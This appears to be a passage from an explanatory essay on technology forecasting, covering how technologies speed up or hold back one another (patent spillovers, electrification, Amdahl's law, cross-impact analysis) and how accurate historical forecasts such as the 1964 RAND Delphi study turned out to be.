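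A forecaster can check a predicted order by redoing the ranking with a stricter pass mark, with the scores expressed differently, and with each company's models left out in turn. If the order changes, the forecaster should give it a probability close to 50 percent. If it stays the same, the main remaining risk is a change that affects only one of the two technologies, such as a new source of funding, a material shortage, or a discovery that removes its hardest problem.

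## How do technologies speed up or hold back one another?

The solution to a technology's hardest problem often comes from a different technology. Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, give early radio as an example. In 1912 engineers combined the triode, a type of vacuum tube, with existing circuit parts to make an amplifier. The amplifier made possible the oscillator, which produces a pure wave, and then the mixer, which shifts a signal's frequency. Engineers used these parts in continuous-wave transmitters and receivers, and broadcasting followed. Someone who knew in 1911 which device depended on which could have predicted the order of these steps without being able to date them.

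Few dependencies are that strict. More often, progress in one field makes progress in another more likely, or two technologies are worth little until both are ready.

### Building complex things from simpler ones

Arthur and Polak simulated the strict kind of dependency with logic circuits. Their program started with a single circuit, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. At each step it randomly wired together 2 to 12 existing circuits and compared the result with a list of needs, such as adding two numbers or checking whether they are equal. It kept a new circuit that came closer to meeting a need than any earlier one, or that did the same job with fewer components. Later circuits could then use it as a component.

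Within 250,000 steps, the program produced circuits as complex as one that adds two 4-bit numbers (binary numbers with four digits). When Arthur and Polak shortened the list of needs to those useful for addition, it produced an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. Blind search would have had no realistic chance of finding that adder, because there are more than 10^177,554 possible functions with 16 inputs and 9 outputs.

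The most informative experiment removed the full adder from the shorter list of needs. A full adder adds two single digits and a carry, which makes it a natural part of any larger adder. Without it on the list, the program did not find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. The program could have built a full adder at any time, but nothing on the list caused it to keep the half-finished versions. A capability can therefore be possible and still take very long to arrive if none of the steps toward it is useful by itself.

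The order of inventions was only partly predictable. Simple circuits generally came before complex ones, but the order of circuits of similar complexity changed from run to run. In some runs the program found implication ("if x then y") before negation ("not x"), although negation is simpler. Occasionally it found the 2-bit adder before the full adder, because partial progress toward the full adder helped with both. Inventions also came in clusters. Soon after the program found a circuit for "x or y", it found versions with three, four and five inputs.

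Some of these results follow from the design of the simulation. The program could combine at most 12 parts at a time, so it had to build anything large in stages. Real engineers don't wire parts together at random, and they can keep working toward a distant goal that brings no benefit until they reach it. The method also worked badly when Arthur and Polak replaced the needs with random functions with no regular pattern. The simulation shows how stepping stones can determine the order in which technologies arrive, but it doesn't show how often they do so in real industries.

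### Progress that spills over into other fields

Researchers can use patents to measure looser links between real technologies, because each patent cites earlier patents that it builds on. *Innovation Network* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr, 2016) used 1.8 million American patents to test whether a burst of invention in one field leads to more invention in the fields that draw on it.

Acemoglu and colleagues first used patent citations from 1975 to 1994 to measure how much each field drew on every other, and after what delay. Suppose that every 100 optics patents received five citations from medical imaging in the seventh year after their invention. If inventors filed 1,000 optics patents in 1990, those patents add 50 to the expected figure for medical imaging in 1997. A field's expected patenting in a given year is the sum of these contributions from all other fields, over delays of one to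 ten years. They then compared expected patenting with actual patenting from 1995 to 2004.

Expected patenting explained 55 percent of the variation in actual patenting. That figure overstates its predictive power, since large fields tend to stay large. A stricter test checks whether a field produces more patents than usual some years after the fields it draws on were unusually active, allowing for changes that affect all fields at once. In that test, expected patenting explained 14 percent of the variation. Among 353 narrowly defined fields, a 10 percent rise in expected patenting was associated with a 3 to 4 percent rise in actual patenting.

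Two of the fields, chemical coatings and nuclear and X-ray technology, illustrate the effect. They had similar patenting rates between 1975 and 1984. Nuclear and X-ray inventors took about a quarter of their outside ideas from electrical measuring and testing, while coatings inventors took a similar share from a group of miscellaneous chemical technologies. Over the next decade, patenting grew much more slowly in electrical measuring than in the chemical group. After 1995, patenting grew twice as fast in coatings as in nuclear and X-ray technology.

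A shared boom or demand from customers could produce the same pattern. To check this, Acemoglu and colleagues repeated the calculation with the fields that draw on a given field, instead of the fields it draws on. The supplying fields mattered more, which supports the idea that knowledge flows from them to the fields they supply. However, the results depend on including at least some computer and communications fields, so they may partly reflect the unusual spread of computing in those years.

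Acemoglu and colleagues write that advances can significantly affect nearby disciplines but rarely very distant ones. The ten most important suppliers of ideas to a field clearly influence it, and the influence weakens beyond those ten. A forecaster can therefore concentrate on a short list of supplying fields. The delays between fields also give some warning, because it takes years for a research slowdown in one field to affect the fields it supplies.

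Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, went further and made forecasts. They used American patents from 1836 to 2017, nearly ten million in all, and a simple equation for a field's long-run growth:

growth of a field = α × (growth of its research effort) + β × (average growth of the fields it cites)

The average is weighted by citations, including the field's citations to itself. The number α measures the return to research effort, and β measures how strongly new inventions depend on existing knowledge.

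Suppose that α and β in the equation are both 0.5, and that research effort grows by 2 percent a year in field 1 and 5 percent in field 2. If each field uses only its own knowledge, their knowledge grows at 2 and 5 percent a year. If each takes half its knowledge from the other, the rates are 2.75 and 4.25 percent, so the slow field holds back the fast one. If research effort in field 1 then grows by 4 percent a year instead of 2, field 2 speeds up from 4.25 to 4.75 percent, even though its own research effort still grows at 5 percent.

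Pichler and colleagues estimated that β was 0.85 for growth over one year and 0.94 for growth over ten. At 0.94, faster growth of research in every field at once would eventually have about 17 times its direct effect. The true value of β is probably lower, because their main equation has no term for years in which patenting rises everywhere, such as when the patent office works through a backlog, and those rises would look like spillovers. Acemoglu and colleagues controlled for such years and found weaker links between narrow fields.

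Pichler and colleagues fitted the model to data up to 2002, predicted patenting for each year from 2003 to 2017, and compared the results with forecasts based only on each field's own history. Using the citation network reduced the average error by about 20 percentage points, for example from 60 percent to 40. Giving the model the true later growth of neighboring fields, which no real forecaster would know, raised the improvement to 28 points. Without that information, the network improved forecasts in only 63 percent of fields and made them significantly worse in 18 percent.

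Patent counts also don't measure capability, such as how well a machine works or what it costs. Pichler and colleagues note that their fixed list of fields leaves out breakthroughs that create new ones. The results are useful for judging which fields will be active, but much less useful for predicting when a given milestone will arrive.

Technologies can form self-reinforcing groups, in which each field supplies ideas to others in the group. *Technology networks* (Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues, 2018) looked for such groups among patent classes. At the start of its data, the average class in a group had about twice as many new patent applications a year as the average class outside, and by 2011 it had ten times as many. Some of the causation may run the other way, because a class with many patents has more chances to become connected to others.

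### Technologies that pay off only together

Ideas can be available for decades and still have little effect, because a technology needs others to go with it. Around 1990, economists were puzzled that productivity was growing slowly despite advances in microelectronics, lasers and biotechnology. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) compared the computer with the dynamo, an electric generator that had also taken a long time to show its value.

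Electric motors drove less than 5 percent of factory machinery in 1900, according to *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023). Devine (1983) found that steam engines still supplied around 80 percent of the capacity. Electricity's share passed 50 percent by 1919 and reached nearly 80 percent in 1929, about 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

The delay arose because factories had been built for steam power. A steam engine is large, so a typical factory had only one. It turned long overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. The first owners to buy electric motors mostly kept this arrangement and used each motor to turn a shaft for a whole group of machines. This saved relatively little, but their buildings and shafts still worked, and replacing them would have cost more than it saved.

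The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in light, single-story buildings whose walls no longer had to support heavy shafts. Materials moved through the plant faster and more reliably. But this required new buildings, cheap power from central stations, and architects and engineers who could design such factories. Utility rates fell substantially only after about 1914, and the strong investment climate of the 1920s encouraged firms to build.

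David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that American manufacturing output grew by more than 5 percent a year relative to the labor and capital used between 1919 and 1929, after growing by less than 1 percent a year for three decades. The growth rate rose in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than many unrelated inventions. Output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that had electrified most.

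Rising wages contributed to the surge along with electricity. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and new laws then kept immigration low. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, so employers had much more to gain from saving labor. David and Wright consider a purely technological explanation inadequate. A forecaster in 1900 would have needed to foresee the war, the change in immigration law and the spread of motors to date the surge correctly.

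Reorganizing a business around a useful technology can make the technology look harmful at first. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it climbs. Suppose a factory with 100 workers makes 100 units a day. It assigns ten of them to spend a year redesigning the plant, so output falls to 90. Official statistics include the lost units but not the new design, so measured productivity falls 10 percent. The next year all 100 workers return to production and make 115 units a day. Measured productivity rises 28 percent, almost twice the real gain of 15 percent.

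Weak productivity figures in the early years of a technology are poor evidence of whether it works, because useful and useless technologies both take up workers' time while firms reorganize around them. Results from the few firms that have already finished reorganizing would be better evidence.

### Designs whose parts depend on one another

Individual motors also let managers rewire one department without shutting down the whole plant, so they could improve the factory a piece at a time. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) presents a theory of why this matters.

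In their model, a technology consists of many components, and its cost is the sum of theirs. An inventor picks a component at random and tries a new version. If the components are connected, changing one also changes the costs of others, for better or worse. The inventor keeps the change only if the combined cost of all the affected components falls. When each change affects d components, including the one that the inventor picked, the cost eventually follows a power law:

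cost = constant × (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

The number γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. With γ = 1, the formula gives these results.

| Components affected by each change (d) | Fall in cost when attempts double | Attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many |
| 3 | 21% | 8 times as many |
| 6 | 11% | 64 times as many |
| 10 | 7% | 1,024 times as many |

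When components affect one another, several random changes have to work out together for a design to improve. Once the cost of a single independent component has fallen by half, a random new version is half as likely to cost less. If the inventor has to redesign three components at once and their combined cost has fallen by half, success becomes one eighth as likely. The total number of components doesn't affect the long-run rate of improvement, so a machine with thousands of nearly independent parts can improve faster than one with ten parts that all affect one another.

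If production is a reasonable stand-in for the number of attempts, the formula is Wright's law. Costs in real industries commonly fall by about 20 percent with each doubling of production, which corresponds to γd = 3.

In real designs, some components have many connections and others have few. The component that is hardest to improve eventually dominates the cost, so its progress determines the progress of the whole. In one of McNerney and colleagues' simulations, where one component was much harder to improve than the other six, the cost stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply on the rare occasions when that component improved. When four components were equally hard to improve, their steps averaged out and the cost fell more steadily. Having a single component that is much harder to improve might explain some of the brief, large advances that M'Hamdi and Jeong found in electronic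 parts.

The evidence for the theory is indirect, because other theories of learning also produce the right kind of curve. McNerney and colleagues proposed a stronger test, comparing engineers' charts of which parts affect which with the history of each product's cost, but their paper did not carry it out. They also point out that a good engineer should do better than random search. The geothermal study described earlier offers some support, since forecasts based on experts' ratings of complexity overlapped well with actual costs for solar panels and wind turbines. If two rival technologies are otherwise similar, the theory suggests that the one whose parts engineers can change separately is the better bet to arrive first.

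### Bottlenecks in research

Research projects have slow components too. Suppose a project takes ten months, half of it for thinking (reading, planning and analysis) and half for laboratory work. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, those five months shrink to half a month, but the laboratory work still takes five. The project now takes 5.5 months, so it goes only about 1.8 times faster. The general formula, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law, is:

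speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the project's time that thinking takes at the start, and s is how many times faster thinking becomes. The table gives the speedup of the whole project for three values of p.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
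| 10% | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

In the bottom two rows, almost everything that AI can contribute comes from its first tenfold improvement, so a second one barely helps. The same limit applies when AI speeds up AI research.

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. As machines make some tasks very cheap, those tasks account for a shrinking share of total spending, and growth comes to depend on essential tasks that remain hard to improve. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call these tasks weak links. In their view, even rapid automation would speed up growth slowly as long as some essential work still required people.

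### Which sciences AI may speed up first

On this reasoning, AI should first speed up fields in which thinking takes most of the time and a computer can check the answer. Mathematics and much of software are the clearest examples. METR's results are consistent with this, since the fastest progress it has measured is on problems with checkable answers. Chemistry and biology come later, because someone has to mix the compounds or grow the cells. Fields that depend on long trials or large construction projects, such as drug development and power generation, should gain least at first.

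Parts of a discipline can also advance at different speeds. Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Working out the shape of one protein by experiment could take a team months or years. AlphaFold learned from structures that such teams had worked out over several decades, so the experiments had to come first. Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists choose a drug to try, but finding out whether the drug helps patients live longer requires a trial, which takes at least five years if it measures five-year survival.

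Better ideas might have eliminated much of the decade-long delay between Fleming's paper on penicillin and the start of serious work at Oxford. More thinking would have done less to shorten the wartime years, when the work was mostly finding better strains of mold and learning to run large tanks.

Speeding up some projects more than others can reverse the order in which they were predicted to finish. Suppose milestone A needs 12 years of work, 95 percent of it thinking, and milestone B needs 8 years, half of it thinking. Without AI, B comes first by four years. If AI makes the thinking in both projects ten times faster, A takes about 1.7 years and B takes 4.4, so A comes first. A forecast of the order made before a large improvement in AI may therefore need revision even if nothing has changed in either field.

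The main objection to this picture is that experiments could become faster and fewer. If better analysis lets the researchers in the first example skip half of their laboratory work, the project goes 3.3 times faster instead of 1.8. If they instead keep all the experiments but use robots that work day and night to do them in a quarter of the time, it goes 5.7 times faster. Simulation could replace some experiments, and AI may help engineers build both the simulations and the robots. The results of Nordhaus's model of the economy similarly depended on how easily computers could replace other inputs. Amdahl's law assumes that thinking can't replace experiments, so it probably underestimates the gains.

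Simulation and automation will speed up research more in some fields than in others. Engineers can simulate the air flowing around a wing because they know the equations and have checked the results in wind tunnels. Nobody has equations that good for how a human body responds to a new drug, and building a trustworthy simulator would itself require many experiments. Robots can pipette faster than people, but a study of aging in mice still has to wait for the mice to age. Physical waiting times like this are the bottlenecks most likely to last. Delays from labor, scheduling or poorly chosen experiments are much more likely to disappear.

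A forecaster can list the steps to a milestone and how long each takes, then ask which steps a computer or robot could shorten. The most useful evidence would be records of how long whole projects take, because reports that scientists write papers or code faster cover only the part that was likely to speed up anyway.

### When pursuing one technology brings another

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "technology coupling" for cases in which developing one technology tends to lead to another, because the second is either a necessary step toward the first or an obvious application of it. The arrival times of the two technologies are linked, so anyone who promotes one has to consider the other.

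Bostrom's main example is whole brain emulation, which would mean scanning a human brain in great detail and running a working copy on a computer. Some people favor this route to machine intelligence because the result would resemble a human mind. But to build an emulation, researchers would have to learn much more about how brains process information. Others could use part of that knowledge to build brain-inspired AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular brain. Bostrom worried that brain-inspired AI might arrive first and be less safe than either an emulation or an AI built on different principles.

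Suppose emulation needs ten advances in scanning and neuroscience, which arrive one after another at a steady pace, and brain-inspired AI needs only the first six. Doubling the research budget might bring all ten forward, but the AI would also come sooner and would still arrive first. More money for emulation could never put it ahead, because emulation requires every advance that the AI needs. If the AI instead needed a separate advance that arrived after the tenth, emulation would come first.

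The argument therefore depends on how much brain science each technology needs, which nobody knows. It is also partly out of date, because today's leading AI systems are neural networks only loosely inspired by the brain, and they became highly capable without anyone emulating a human brain. Even so, forecasters who treat any two coupled technologies as independent will misjudge the chance of getting one without the other.

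### Cross-impact analysis

Since the 1960s, forecasters have tried to quantify how technologies speed up or hold back one another. In 1968 Theodore Gordon and H. Hayward published cross-impact analysis, a computer method that combines the probabilities of individual events with estimates of how each event would change the probabilities of the others.

Take two technologies, A and B, and a fixed deadline. A has a probability of 0.5. B has a probability of 0.6 if A arrives and 0.2 if it doesn't. The overall probability of B is then:

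0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40

Suppose a government funds A heavily and raises its probability to 0.8. The new probability of B is:

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52

The program raises B by 12 percentage points without supporting B directly.

When there were many events, Gordon and Hayward used a computer to simulate possible futures. According to the Millennium Project's *Cross-Impact Method*, the early programs worked almost exactly like an earlier game called Future. The computer picked an event at random, determined whether it happened, adjusted the probabilities of the events it affected, and then picked another until none were left. It repeated this process many times and tallied the results.

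In the example, the computer might simulate A first, with a probability of 0.5, and then B, with a probability of 0.6 if A happens and 0.2 if it doesn't. If it simulates B first, B's probability is 0.4. For the numbers to be consistent, A's probability must then rise to 0.75 if B happens and fall to 0.33 if it doesn't. Over thousands of runs, A happens in about half and B in about 40 percent, whichever the computer simulates first.

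Experts' estimates are rarely this consistent. If an expert gives A a 50 percent chance and B a 40 percent chance, and says B has a 60 percent chance if A arrives, then B must have a 20 percent chance if A doesn't. An expert who says 30 percent instead has contradicted herself, because B's overall chance would then be 45 percent. Finding such contradictions is one of the method's benefits, since it forces experts to state what they believe about the links between technologies.

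The calculation for the government program also assumes that A causes the change in B's probability. If A and B tend to arrive together only because both depend on cheaper batteries, funding A alone will leave the probability of B at 0.4. An expert can correctly estimate how likely B is if A happens without knowing whether A affects B, so the analyst has to ask separately how likely B would be if someone deliberately pushed A forward.

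The early programs also did not forecast the order of events, because they determined their outcomes in random order. To predict an order, a forecaster would have to add dates and estimate how one event's effect on another depends on when the first occurs.

The work grows quickly with the number of events. For each pair, experts have to estimate how each event would affect the other, which makes 2 estimates for two events, 90 for ten and 380 for twenty. At five minutes per estimate, a panel would need almost 32 hours for twenty events, before resolving the contradictions.

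Even a complete and consistent set of estimates for pairs of technologies can fail to determine how likely it is that all of them will arrive. Suppose three technologies each have a 50 percent chance of arriving, and knowing whether one arrives doesn't change the odds for either of the others. If all three are fully independent, the chance of getting all of them is 12.5 percent. But the same estimates also allow a chance of zero, if any two technologies together rule out the third, or 25 percent, if any two together guarantee it. Experts would therefore have to judge larger combinations of events as well as pairs. Twenty events have more than a million possible combinations, so in practice analysts have to limit the list to a few events or assume that most combinations have no effects beyond those of their pairs.

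## How well did earlier forecasters date and order inventions?

Four years before Theodore Gordon published cross-impact analysis, he and Olaf Helmer ran a large forecasting experiment at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. They asked experts about events up to fifty years ahead, so most of the forecast dates have now passed (Gordon and Helmer, 1964, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*).

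Some earlier forecasters used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires separately and anonymously so that a loud or senior colleague can't sway the group. The organizers send everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for unusual ones, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds.

The study had 82 participants, including the writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. About half worked for RAND or advised it. They formed six panels, on subjects such as science, automation, space and weapons. Each panel answered four rounds of questions, with an average of 14.5 people responding per round. For most events, each expert gave the year by which they thought the event had a 50 percent chance of happening, and Gordon and Helmer reported the median of those years.

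### Dates and order in the 1964 study

The table shows eight events from the study whose outcomes are fairly clear. A range means the median comes from the event's position in a list ordered by median date. The actual years and the count of pairs below do not come from Gordon and Helmer.

| Event | Median forecast | Actual year |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide satellite communications | 1968 | 1969 |
| People land on the Moon and return | 1968–70 | 1969 |
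| X-ray laser | 1983–86 | 1984 |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | Not by late 2026 |
| Affordable control of regional weather | 1990 | Not by late 2026 |
| Rocket propellant made on the Moon | 1990 | Not by late 2026 |
| General immunization against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | Not by late 2026 |
| Correction of some hereditary defects by changing genes | 2000 | 2000 |

Four of the dates were right to within about two years, and the other four were wrong by at least 32 years.

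Eight events make 28 pairs, but in six of them neither event has happened, which leaves 22 to score. The panels ordered 18 of those correctly, or 82 percent. All four mistakes involve the correction of hereditary defects, which the science panel expected last but which arrived before fusion power, weather control, lunar propellant and general immunization.

The 82 percent is less impressive than it looks. Thirteen of the 18 correct pairs include the Moon landing or the satellite network. The United States was already working on both in 1964, so it was easy to predict that they would come before fusion power. Among the other six events, the panels got five pairs right and four wrong, which is little better than chance.

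Some of the outcomes are debatable:

- The question about X-ray lasers also mentioned gamma rays, and nobody has built a gamma-ray laser. If the event therefore counts as not having happened, the score falls to 13 of 18.
- In December 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel. If that counts as controlled fusion power, the score rises to 21 of 25.
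- The year 2000 is when French doctors reported that gene therapy had restored the immune systems of several infants. The first trial was in 1990, and the first European approval of a gene therapy was in 2012. Either date would make the forecast a decade or so wrong without changing the order.
- The satellite network reached worldwide coverage about three weeks before the Moon landing, so the panels got that pair right by very little.

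The space panel also wrongly placed a human landing on Mars ahead of small unmanned probes leaving the solar system. Pioneer 10 passed the orbit of Neptune in 1983 and Voyager 1 entered interstellar space in 2012, but nobody has landed on Mars. A probe needs no food, air or return journey, so a forecaster could have worked out the likely order from the requirements alone.

Agreement within the panels was a poor guide to accuracy. When Gordon and Helmer repeated a question, the range covering the middle half of the answers typically narrowed to five eighths of its original width. But three quarters of the science panel's answers gave fusion power, regional weather control and general immunization at least even odds of arriving by 2000, and none of the three has arrived.

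The experts were also too confident. Gordon and Helmer asked some panels for the year by which they were 90 percent sure an event would happen. That year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year they gave for 50 percent. The median forecast for fusion power was 22 years ahead, so its 90 percent date would be about 40 years ahead, or 2004. The same calculation gives 2011 for weather control and lunar propellant and 2018 for general immunization. These four events, half of those in the table, all missed their 90 percent dates, when only about one in ten should have. The misses are large, but eight hand-picked events can't establish how overconfident the panels were overall.

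Many of the dates depended on political decisions. Gordon and Helmer asked the weapons panel for separate forecasts under existing policy and under a crash program. For more than half of the weapons, the panel expected a crash program to cut the wait at least in half. The Moon landing had such a program, but governments did not fund the one that a Mars landing would have needed.

### Hit rates from larger collections

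Other researchers have scored larger collections of forecasts, though usually only on whether each event happened in time. In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) had a panel of technologists and futurists rate these innovations in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*

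Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of which was a novel. Ten senior civilian scientists in the US Army graded each forecast from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Kott and Perconti also summarize two other studies. Fye, Charbonneau, Hay and Mullins scored technology forecasts by how accurate their dates were, and Parente and Anderson-Parente revisited a set of predictions about mental health care after thirty years. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with what had happened since.

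| Forecasts | Number | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American predictions, 1890–1940 (Wise) | Many | Fulfilled, or on the way to it | Under 50% |
| Kahn and Wiener's innovations for 2000 (Albright) | 100 | The panel judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50% |
| Mental health care, 1981 to 2011 | 18 | The event happened, or failed to happen, as predicted | 72% |
| Military technology for about 2020 (Kott and Perconti) | 81 | A working system existed somewhere by 2020 | 76% |
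| Technology 1 to 10 years ahead (Fye and colleagues) | Many | The event came close to the predicted year | 38–39% |
| Technology 11 or more years ahead (Fye and colleagues) | Many | The event came close to the predicted year | 14% |

Much of the gap between 76 percent and 14 percent could come from the scoring rules. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the error was at most 30 percent of the predicted wait. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that a guided shell would arrive in 2020. Under their rule, the forecast would succeed only if the shell arrived between mid-2012 and mid-2027. If it arrived in 2000, the forecast would fail under that rule, but Kott and Perconti would count it as a success because the shell existed by 2020.

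The high score for military forecasts therefore shows that most of the predicted weapons and sensors were possible within about 25 years. Because nearly every forecast had the same deadline, the score is only weak evidence that the forecasters knew when each one would arrive, and no evidence that they knew the order.

In *The Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener called all hundred innovations very likely, which most readers would take to mean a chance of at least 80 percent, but by Albright's scoring, fewer than half arrived on time. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that reviewed the book, considered the scoring method reasonable.

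The mental health study covers only 18 predictions, but it has an advantage over the others because half of its predictions said that something would happen and half said that something would not. A forecaster's tendency to expect change would therefore have neither helped nor hurt the score. Thirteen predictions were right, and coin tosses would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty.

### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

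Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps most of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for the date of something that would develop gradually. In the third round, their automation panel's median date for a machine that could "comprehend" standard IQ tests and score above 150 was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. For the fourth round, Gordon and Helmer explained that "comprehend" only meant being able to answer printed questions. The median then moved to 1990 and the range narrowed to 1984 to 2000, so some of the earlier disagreement was probably about what the question meant.

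Graders have a lot of freedom in scoring a vague forecast. *The Delphi Method* (Gordon, 2016), a guide to the technique, lists 13 forecasts from the 1964 study as on target and five as big misses. One of the 13 is automatic translation, which the science panel expected between 1971 and 1975. Translation programs existed then, but they were far too crude for most purposes, and decades passed before ordinary people used them every day. Another is the oral contraceptive, for which the panel's median was 1970. American regulators had approved the pill in 1960, so this forecast counts as a success only if it was about making contraception simple and cheap enough for wide use.

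Gordon called his review cursory, and he was judging his own study. Even graders with no stake in the result can get different scores depending on the rule they choose. Kott and Perconti got 76 percent by averaging the grades, 81 percent by counting every forecast that was at least half true, and 89 percent by counting every forecast that pointed to a promising direction for research. Under the last rule, a forecast of fusion power would count as a success, because researchers have made significant progress on it and governments still fund it.

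Graders also change forecasts when they turn them into scorable statements. Kott and Perconti removed qualifications, so "possible by 2020 if research goes well" became "available by 2020", which is unfair to a careful forecaster. They also dropped statements too vague to assess, which may have differed in accuracy from the ones they kept.

News reports can make a forecast look more authoritative than it was. Time's *The Futurists* reported that 82 scientists in the RAND study agreed that people would land on Mars before 2000, but only the space panel was asked about Mars, and the date was the median of perhaps 15 answers.

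People also remember and reprint the forecasts that came true. In 2014 newspapers praised Asimov for describing that year accurately in a 1964 article, but Kott and Perconti know of no one who has scored the whole article. Thousands of people wrote about the future in the 1960s, so some were bound to look prescient. *The Year 2000* is a fairer test, because it established Kahn as a leading futurist long before anyone could check its forecasts.

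A list of forecasts also leaves out inventions that nobody predicted, so a forecaster whose ten safe predictions all come true scores 100 percent even after missing the most important invention of the period. Kott and Perconti consider this omission a more serious limitation than the graders' disagreements, because an army can suffer as much from a weapon it never imagined as from one that fails to arrive.

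Probabilities are the most useful information missing from most old forecasts. Without them we can't compute a Brier score, check calibration, or distinguish a forecaster who was 95 percent sure and wrong from one who thought the event only slightly more likely than not. The 1964 study is a partial exception, because it asked for the dates by which an event had a 50 percent and a 90 percent chance of happening.

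### Do forecasters expect breakthroughs within their own lifetimes?

Some critics suspect that forecasters choose dates that suit them. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would be able to copy their minds into computers. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, each had chosen a date close to their own seventieth birthday. Kevin Kelly later named the claim that people place hopeful predictions about technology just inside their own lifetimes the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

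The evidence for Maes's pattern was only anecdotal, and the pattern could arise even if the forecasters never thought about dying. If several people aged about 40 all say that something is thirty years away, each will name a year close to their 70th birthday.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the claim in 2012 on 95 predictions about when AI would arrive. If forecasters were choosing dates near the end of their own lives, the predictions should have clustered around their expected deaths, but they ranged from well before to well after. This is good evidence against a strict version of the law, but weaker evidence against the idea that hope makes people's dates somewhat too early, which could be true without any cluster.

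Some famous predictions also set dates well beyond their authors' lifetimes. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, born in 1838, extended what he saw as an accelerating trend and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest (Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025). Von Foerster would have turned 115 on the doomsday he and his colleagues calculated.

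### Which technologies forecasters predicted best

Forecasts about computing and communications have come true more often than others. About 80 percent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in those fields were correct, but fewer than about half were correct in every other field. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap. Forecasts about technologies that gather, process or disrupt information received an average grade of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for forecasts about weapons, vehicles and armor. Forecasts about sensors scored 0.95, and those about weapons that fire at visible targets scored 0.50.

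The score of 0.50 is partly an accident of how Kott and Perconti built their list, which includes two pairs of contradictory forecasts. In one pair, two sources predicted that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft, and a third predicted that no laser weapons would be available on aircraft or ground vehicles. The other pair is about electromagnetic guns. At most one forecast in each pair could be right, so the pairs move the average toward one half. The effect is small because these are only four of the 43 forecasts about physical technologies. If each pair scored one point, leaving them out would raise their average only from 0.65 to about 0.67.

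Albright attributes the greater success of computing forecasts to the field's steady trends. By 1967 computers had been getting better and cheaper for years, and the trend continued, so forecasters could work out what would become affordable. Falling costs also let more people experiment, which helped keep the trend going. This explanation fits Farmer and Lafond's finding that past rates of improvement help predict future ones. No comparable trend existed for controlling the weather or immunizing people against every infection.

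Forecasters may also have been right about computing without any special insight, because they expected rapid change everywhere and computing did advance rapidly. The economist John Kay argues that someone in 1966 who expected materials, transport, medicine and daily life to keep changing at the same pace would have predicted far more change than happened, and that electronics was the only large exception.

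Lists that mostly predict new inventions can't separate these explanations. A better test would include many predictions that something would not happen. Wise compared both kinds of prediction and found that Americans who predicted no change were about as accurate as those who predicted change. He also found that technical expertise helped little, if at all, and that specialists were no more accurate in their own fields than outside them.

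Albright's explanation is more useful to a forecaster, because anyone can check for a long, steady trend before making a prediction. The forecaster still has to extend the trend correctly. Kurzweil's 2001 curve for computing rose far too steeply because he expected the rate of improvement itself to keep increasing.

Forecasts of a steady trend can also be wrong because forecasters misjudge how people will respond. The RAND population panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000 and about 8 billion in 2100. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, notes that the world already had 7.8 billion people in 2020, so the panel was off by about 80 years. The panel had deliberately forecast slower growth than the past trend implied, and its members agreed much less about how many people would accept birth control than about whether contraceptives would be available.

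Wise found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Kahn and Wiener's list of a hundred innovations included automated grocery and department stores. Looking back, Kay thought that companies could have built these stores but that shoppers did not want them.

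## Which AI capabilities were expected first, and which came first?

The experts of 1964 had no general rule for which machine abilities would come first. AI researchers have had one since the 1980s, when Hans Moravec and several other roboticists noticed that tasks people find hard were often easy for computers, and vice versa. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec observed that a computer could play checkers or take an intelligence test like an adult, but that nobody could give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This became known as Moravec's paradox, and it implies that AI will master mathematics before it can clear a dinner table.

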